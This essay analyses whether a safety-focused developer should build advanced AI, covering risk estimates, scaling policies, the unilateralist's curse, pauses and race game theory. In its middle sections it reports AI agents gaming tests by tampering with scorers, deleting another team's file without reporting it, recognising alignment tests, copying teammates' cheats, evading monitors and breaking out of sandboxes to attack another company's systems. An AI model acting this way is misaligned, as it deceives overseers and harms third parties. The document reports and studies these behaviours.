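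Lists of such estimates often omit what each number measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Christiano at 46%, between the AI scientist Yann LeCun at less than 0.01% and Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Christiano's 46% comes from his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, where it is the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building human-level AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

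Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On their view, *m* and *r* are both close to 100%, no matter who builds it.

Amodei once put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10–25%, in a remark that Scher and colleagues quote. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small". The two statements are compatible, since the first is a forecast and the second is about what is possible. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

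The argument for building depends on the claim about what is possible, and Amodei gives little evidence for it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. By Patel's account, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

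### When care matters most

The overall level of danger affects how much a careful project can achieve. Suppose that care cuts the odds of catastrophe to a third. A 50% risk, which is odds of 1 to 1, would fall to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. The factor of three is invented, and the last column uses the earlier assumption that the careful project has a 30% chance of deciding the outcome.

| Risk from rivals | Risk from careful project | Difference | Cut in total risk |
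|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 25.0% | 25.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

Building AI more carefully than others would reduces the risk most when the danger is large but not overwhelming. People who think the risk is about 2% can gain little from a safer builder, though they may be happy to build for other reasons. If the risk is 99%, a careful project is still almost certain to end in catastrophe, and even a small chance of a halt would be worth more than building carefully.

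Christiano's even odds fall in the middle, where the case for a careful builder should be strongest. Yet he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months, possibly a year.

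A careful developer's precautions no longer apply once its files are stolen. In the invented example, the careful project carries a 15% risk and its rivals 30%. If there were a 45% chance that a thief took the system and finished it as carelessly as the rivals would, the project's true risk would be about 22%, which is enough to cancel the whole benefit of building.

### Evidence that developers differ

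Some AI companies take more precautions than others. For its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. But no company scored above a D on preparations for catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it is not neutral, though the panel set the grades.

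Tests of the models themselves show larger gaps. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its safety tests. It includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal by crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

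OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9% of runs. If cheating on ordinary tasks is any guide to how a more capable system would behave, it matters who builds that system.

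But models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A ranking by company would therefore depend on which models it included, and could change within months. The results are also quite noisy because the test has only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

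How developers rank on safety also depends on the danger being considered. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nobody knows which safety-related abilities will matter most in a superintelligence.

Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 was similar. In November 2026 the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In tests where Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, an isolated environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This improvement within one company is larger than most of the differences between companies.

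#### What the tests can miss

A model may score well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

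Cheating can also go undetected. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

Most of these tests involve agents working alone, though companies increasingly run them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a reviewer had accepted the cheat, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

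The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So a low cheating rate for single agents is only somewhat reassuring. If a thousand agents each cheated 0.8% of the time, about eight would cheat, and others might copy them.

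The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, shows how a group of agents can go wrong outside a planned test of this kind. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they left their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had the best score on Gray Swan's cheating test in December, but it was responsible for the worst known incident of the summer. Its newer models may be safer. But Amodei warns against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

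Cheating rates also can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe. A weak system can cheat constantly and be unable to do much harm, while a superintelligence might need to misbehave only once to cause one. A developer whose rate is ten times lower than its rivals' has shown that it is better at something relevant, but not that *m* is a tenth of *r*, or even much lower than *r*.

### Whether caution survives competition

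A company's current practices are a poor guide to *m* if it would abandon them in a close race. The three main developers have published policies on how much risk they will accept, and all three policies now make some allowance for what rivals do.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures did not keep pace with its models' abilities. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any frontier rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the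 US government to act.

Under its policy since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a delay only when it clearly leads or is the only developer without a strong case for safety. If even one equally capable rival also lacked such a case, neither promise would apply, though Anthropic could still choose to delay.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* moved in the same direction. The first version, in December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

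Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The February 2025 version describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they reduce the danger to society only if all relevant organisations provide them. It adds that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

This reasoning has some merit, because if a rival has already released a system that helps people make weapons, one company's refusal to release a similar system protects fewer people than it would have before. But it undermines the third premise. The argument for building is most persuasive when rivals are careless, which is also when these policies allow a developer to become less careful. OpenAI's version preserves some difference between *m* and *r*, because the company promises to remain more protective than the rival. Under the other two texts, the difference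 could disappear.

Companies can do more than the policies require, as Anthropic did when it voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed. He thinks Anthropic made some costly decisions that were right but put its own interests first in other cases. He adds that outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a company did the right thing by choice or because it had no alternative.

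In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Unlike the policy changes, this made the company more accountable while competition was intensifying. The evaluators check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. They could make it much harder for the company to cut corners in secret. But Amodei describes their job as verifying and reporting, and he doesn't mention a power to stop a release.

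### Why a builder's confidence is weak evidence

The people who judge a project safe enough to continue often have money, status and years of work invested in it. Researchers who think nobody can build superintelligence safely are also less likely to found an AI company or stay at one. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the builders' confidence, because they would die along with everyone else, and a company trying only to sell its products would hardly want its head of alignment to talk about extinction. Still, outsiders have good reason to discount a developer's confidence in itself.

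Even if every developer were honest and unselfish, the most optimistic one would in effect decide whether advanced AI gets built, and that developer would probably have underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem, which arises when any member of a group can act alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

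Suppose five developers each consider launching the same dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one launches it is about 67%. With ten developers, it would be about 89%. To bring the risk for a group of five down to 20%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 4%.

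If all five instead relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a launch would be 20%. Real developers probably fall between this case and full independence, since they read the same research but run many of their own tests.

The curse also affects how far a developer should trust its own judgement. Suppose the system was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone examined it, and each developer is right 80% of the time. A developer that judges the system safe can be 80% confident that it is, if it knows nothing else. If it then learns that the other four have independently judged the system dangerous, the chance that it is safe falls to less than 2%. To go ahead anyway, the developer would have to believe that its judgement was far better than everyone else's.

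The simplest remedy Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose is for the members of the group to share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. If they can't, each can consider what it should conclude from being the only one willing to go ahead, and require stronger evidence before acting. Sensible bidders at an auction reason in a similar way, because the winner is likely to have overestimated the prize. Members can also defer to a vote, or to an institution with the authority to decide.

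In the example, requiring a majority vote, with at least three of the five developers judging the system safe, would cut the chance of launching a dangerous one from 67% to about 6%. If developers were as good at recognising safe systems as dangerous ones, a safe system would still be approved 94% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would nearly eliminate dangerous launches, but it would also block a safe system two times out of three.

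AI companies would find these remedies hard to adopt. They guard their best evidence as trade secrets, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The remedies also work only if everyone has the same aim. A developer may proceed because it wants the rewards, even if it agrees with its rivals about the danger, and better reasoning won't change that. Someone outside the companies would have to enforce the group's decision.

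### Whether safety work can make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, raise the stranger worry that a project's care could make it dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

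Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They don't extend it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

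The first premise is the easiest to question, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that the failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. They add that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. They also doubt that AI could solve the problem by doing safety research. If its abilities to protect and to harm grew together, the balance between them would fluctuate, and once AI was very powerful, a single lapse in protection would be enough to cause disaster.

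That objection bears on current plans, since according to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while it is being built. But the objection assumes that the danger keeps growing indefinitely. In Bostrom's models, the transition risk occurs only once, and people who survive the arrival of superintelligence have passed the main danger. Someone who expects the main danger to pass in this way need not think that failure is certain.

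Another reply is to limit the damage of a failure instead of trying to prevent it, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they think the same weaknesses would make these measures fail in an extreme disaster. They also think some of the measures would delay the first failure until AI was more powerful. They concede that certain precautions both make failure less likely and limit its damage, like handles on the rock face that help prevent a fall and also give the climber something to grab.

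The argument also covers only the first failure, and people may carry on after it. Suppose that without safety work an early failure kills 10,000 people, and that with safety work the first failure comes later and kills 10 million. If the early disaster would always persuade people to stop, safety work would have to prevent the later one more than 99.9% of the time to be worth doing. But if there were a 70% chance that people carried on and suffered the later disaster anyway, safety work would need to prevent it only about 30% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much the value of safety work depends on whether a small disaster would make people stop.

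Cappelen and colleagues discuss a related reply, that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety work makes the failure in one round of AI development worse, it does the same in every later round, and that the people who have to apply the lessons may be too slow to keep up with AI. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and it falls far below their threshold for a failure, but it helped persuade the head of a leading company to call for a slowdown. This supports their view that it is better for AI to fail early, while the damage is small. But developers went on building more powerful models, so a larger accident could still follow.

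The third premise is more plausible for some kinds of safety work than for others. Methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI which seems safe will attract more money and so develop faster. Other precautions, such as withholding a dangerous model or limiting what it can access, don't have this effect. A developer that wants to claim its project is safer must therefore show that it would take these other precautions even if that meant losing its lead. A record of well-behaved products isn't enough, because good behaviour also persuades customers and investors to pay for the next, more powerful system.

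## What one more developer changes

A developer's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if it builds advanced AI and what would have happened if it had not. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so developers and their critics have to guess at it, and both can easily guess in their own favour.

### Replaceability

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that somebody else would soon do the same work anyway. If so, their work does less harm than it appears to, but also less good. If a rival would have released an equivalent model three months later, a company can disown most of the harm its model does, but it must also give up most of the credit for any diseases the model helps cure.

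Suppose that a new company's work on capabilities would add 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if nobody else did it, and that its safety research would remove 3. (These figures are invented.) If others would have done 80% of both anyway, the company adds 0.8 points and removes 0.6, a net increase of 0.2 points. Discounting both equally makes the company matter less, but it can't turn a harmful company into a helpful one. If the company discounted only the harm, it would count 0.8 points added and all 3 removed, and would seem to lower the risk by 2.2 points.

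Using two different discounts can be legitimate because capable models earn more money than safety research does, so rivals may be quicker to replace the models than the research. In the example, the company lowers the risk if others would have done less than about 73% of its safety work. But it needs evidence that they would have done less, and the others include universities, non-profits and government institutes that do safety research without building frontier models. The argument is also weak for methods that make a model both safer and more useful, since rivals have a commercial reason to invent those themselves.

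Even if rivals were certain to reach superintelligence, reaching it sooner adds risk because it leaves less time for safety research. Suppose the transition risk is 20% on the day a company reaches superintelligence, six months before its rivals would have. Arriving early has added about one percentage point of risk if safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, and nearly six points if research halves the risk each year.

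Anthropic has argued against stopping alone because another lab would take its place. In June 2026 it wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*. Quartz (2026) reported the same argument, and also Anthropic's claim that its Claude models now contribute more than 80% of the code added to its codebase.

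This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a leading company speeds up its rivals, they should slow down at least a little when it stops. A company that expects its rivals to copy its safety practices should also expect them to respond to its new models.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if entering the field and leaving it have different effects. A new company may have sped up AI a great deal when there were only two or three serious competitors. By late 2026, according to Amodei, American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so any one of them could drop out without changing the pace much. Anthropic could then be right that leaving now would achieve little, even if its critics are right that it did harm by entering.

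### How an entrant speeds up its rivals

When Altman proposed in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, he was imagining a substitute for Google, but OpenAI became an additional competitor. Anthropic followed in 2021, Musk's xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All three presented themselves at least partly as a safer choice than the existing companies, none of which closed. These cases count against the idea that a careful project displaces a dangerous one.

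Some of a new company's resources would otherwise have gone to other developers. The researchers who left for Anthropic would have worked on somebody else's models, probably OpenAI's. It is harder to judge where the money would have gone. Channel Insider, citing Reuters, put Anthropic's value at roughly $965 billion after a funding round in 2026. Some of its investors would have backed other AI companies, and some might never have invested in AI at all, but nobody knows the proportions.

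OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest example of one developer affecting other companies' schedules. Google had comparable chatbots but had kept them from the public. In December, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the same week, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Anthropic released Claude in March, after holding back its first version the year before.

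So a laboratory founded to keep Google from controlling AI ended up pushing Google to release AI sooner. It is impossible to say how much sooner. Another company would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, but Google might have stayed cautious for another six months or another three years.

ChatGPT also depended on a technique from safety research. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback, partly as a step towards getting AI systems to do what people want. They published it and others adopted it, as safety researchers generally hope. But the technique also made language models much better at following instructions, which made them worth selling. A company that counts published safety methods among its benefits should also count effects like this.

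#### Distillation

Rivals can learn from a company's products even if the company publishes nothing. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

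People disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

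If the US official is right, American companies are speeding up the rivals whose progress they cite as a reason not to stop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This weakens Amodei's claim that not building AI simply hands it to authoritarian powers, since they might still build it but would take longer.

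The argument is much weaker for a single company, because the gain comes from slowing all the American companies together. If Anthropic had never existed, Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models. Anthropic adds only its best model's lead over the next best one available, which is a few months of progress at most and sometimes nothing.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company can be a good influence on its rivals. It can publish safety techniques for them to use, and it can adopt responsible practices that attract talented people, which presses other companies to match them. It can also give the public detailed analyses of the risks so that governments can oversee the industry better.

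Amodei's example of the second is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls "X". He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it is one executive's recollection, and he calls the practice only "X", so readers can't check it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that it could mislead. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise X to fit in, so other companies may overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

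Amodei adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could improve its rivals' practices from second place, it doesn't need to lead, and that leading also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. Anthropic would have to show that the *extra* influence it gets from leading is worth the extra speed, which is harder than making the case for having any influence at all.

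#### Practices that spread

The best-documented example is the policy stating how much risk a developer will accept. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

The order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had been promoting the idea and helped Anthropic with its policy. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Neither builds frontier AI. They might have persuaded the other companies without Anthropic, though having one company willing to go first probably helped.

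Looser rules may also spread by example. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have been responding to the same competition.

The events of autumn 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September call to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

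*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI may be imitating each other, or both may be worried by the same things.

The pseudonymous critic CA23, who examined Anthropic's plans at length on LessWrong, calls them "deeply flawed". But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) also lists points in their favour, including that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, compared with what they would have done without it. This claim is more credible from a critic than from the company, but a probable improvement at some competitors may not make up for the added speed.

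#### Evidence and influence on policy

A frontier developer can tell outsiders what is happening inside the industry, including how fast AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic had also shared figures on how much of its research work AI could do.

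These disclosures changed minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest reason all six of them now expect AI to be able to take over AI research completely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They concluded that a pause was urgent. A secretive company in Anthropic's position might not have given them this warning. But Anthropic was partly disclosing its own acceleration, and it would have had less to warn about if it had stayed away from the frontier.

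Commercial success also gives a company political influence, which CA23 counts as another point in Anthropic's favour. Karpf distrusts this influence even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he wants regulation to change them rather than leaving the AI industry to police itself. A rule proposed by a company with a stake in it can still be a good rule. But legislators may hear much more about measures that suit the leading companies than about a halt, which would suit none of them.

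### What restraint by one company buys

Anthropic's recent steps allow a rough estimate of one company's influence over the pace of AI. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

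He called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. But in the AI Futures Project's model, postponing the training run delays the world's arrival at dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The company has postponed one training run but continued its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

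A waiting period has a larger effect, because it keeps each new model from researchers for a time. Lifland estimates the delay to AI that can fully automate AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
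|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because slower research delays the next model, which slows the research after that. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

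None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose again that the transition risk is 20%. Two more weeks of safety research would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point if research removes 10% of the risk each year, and by about half a point if research halves it each year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, not just one or two, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

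Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into improving capabilities. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. They roughly estimate that lowering this share from 64% to 15% in January 2027, for the company in their illustration, would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which brings more of its benefit later.

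#### When only one company holds back

A company that holds back alone can delay the frontier only until the next company catches up. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, Anthropic's 14-day rule could delay the frontier by roughly four weeks at most, however long it kept the rule, and a 90-day wait by Anthropic alone might add very little to that.

Restraint therefore matters most for whichever company is ahead. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested that the lab with the best model should let everyone else have it but not use it for frontier research itself. The frontier would still advance, although Howard thought it would stand still by definition, because a rival could use the model to build a better one and might do so sooner with the leader's help. The proposal would help with Howard's main concern, the balance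 of power between labs, and he doesn't want to slow AI down.

#### How far to trust the estimates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the forecasts work. The model starts with METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and extends the trend until AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but this loop is limited because good ideas become harder to find and experiments need computing power. Data support some of the model's settings, but the rest are "intuitive guesses".

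The loop has already run faster than the model predicted. The November update infers from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Other models give quite different dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February before the recent acceleration, uses eight settings instead of 33 and puts the near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the AI Futures model to reflect the difficulty of teaching AI to judge whether a result has real value outside the experiment. In the modified model, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if that skill improves as quickly as the rest of research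 taste, or by February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference is at least four times the shift caused by the 60–90-day wait.

The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates. Each delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, so some errors will appear in both runs and cancel out. But an error about how much AI helps with research would not cancel, because the delay depends on that help. If AI gave no help, a waiting period would cause no delay, and the more researchers depend on the newest AI, the longer the delay becomes.

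The estimates also leave out how rivals respond to one company's restraint, which may be its most important effect. Two weeks is a small gain if Anthropic waits alone, but a larger one if its example helps bring about a 90-day rule for everybody. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the pause does not lead others to pause. This would test replaceability directly, though the company could lose ground in the meantime. Irving warns that the company would have to rely on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions when deciding whether to resume, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

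## What happens when every developer reasons this way

Any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use the argument for building. OpenAI's founders applied it to Google in 2015, and Anthropic applies it to the rest of the industry. American and Chinese officials can apply it to each other's countries. They can't all be the most careful, and if they all build because they think they are, each may face a higher risk than if everyone had held back.

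### Two developers who distrust each other

In this invented example, two developers each decide whether to build, and both care only about avoiding a catastrophe. If neither builds, the risk is 5%. Each thinks the risk would be 15% if it built alone and 30% if only the other built. If both build, each expects a 27% risk, which is higher than the two projects' average of 22.5% because racing makes both less careful.

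| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 5% | 30% |
| Developer builds | 15% | 27% |

Building triples the risk if the rival holds back and lowers it by three percentage points if the rival builds, so the best choice depends on *q*, the chance that the rival builds. Holding back carries a risk of 5 + 25*q* percent and building a risk of 15 + 12*q* percent, so building is safer only if *q* is above 10/13, or about 77%.

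This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each developer does best by holding back if it trusts the other to hold back too. The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. Either both hold back and the risk is 5%, or both build and the risk is 27%. Both developers prefer the lower risk, but mutual suspicion can keep them both building.

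The 77% threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If racing added nothing to the average risk of 22.5%, the threshold would be 57%. If the risk when both developers build were 29%, the threshold would be 91%. If that risk were above 30%, neither developer should build, whatever the other did.

The developers also can't both be right about who is more careful. Suppose one has the 15% project and the other the 30% project. The more dangerous developer should always hold back, because if its rival builds, the risk is 15% if it stays out and 27% if it builds too. Once it holds back, the safer developer should hold back too. If they are equally careful, at 22.5% each, neither should build, whatever the other does. In this example, both build only if at least one of them is wrong about the risks.

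Real developers also want profit, fame or victory over a rival country, which can make building advanced AI attractive even to a developer that knows halting would be safer.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who want their country to race usually have a different game in mind. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then revises it. AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

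| Outcome | Racers' view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Racers see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

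The revised view lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because an AI catastrophe would hurt the winner too. With that change alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game when mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone because the leader might not be able to dominate the others. A rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and AI that is only slightly better might not bring military victory. They raise the value of mutual restraint because countries that cooperate can work on safety together with less risk of war.

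Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence brings decisive military power and that states care most about survival, and argue that a race threatens survival by making war and loss of control more likely.

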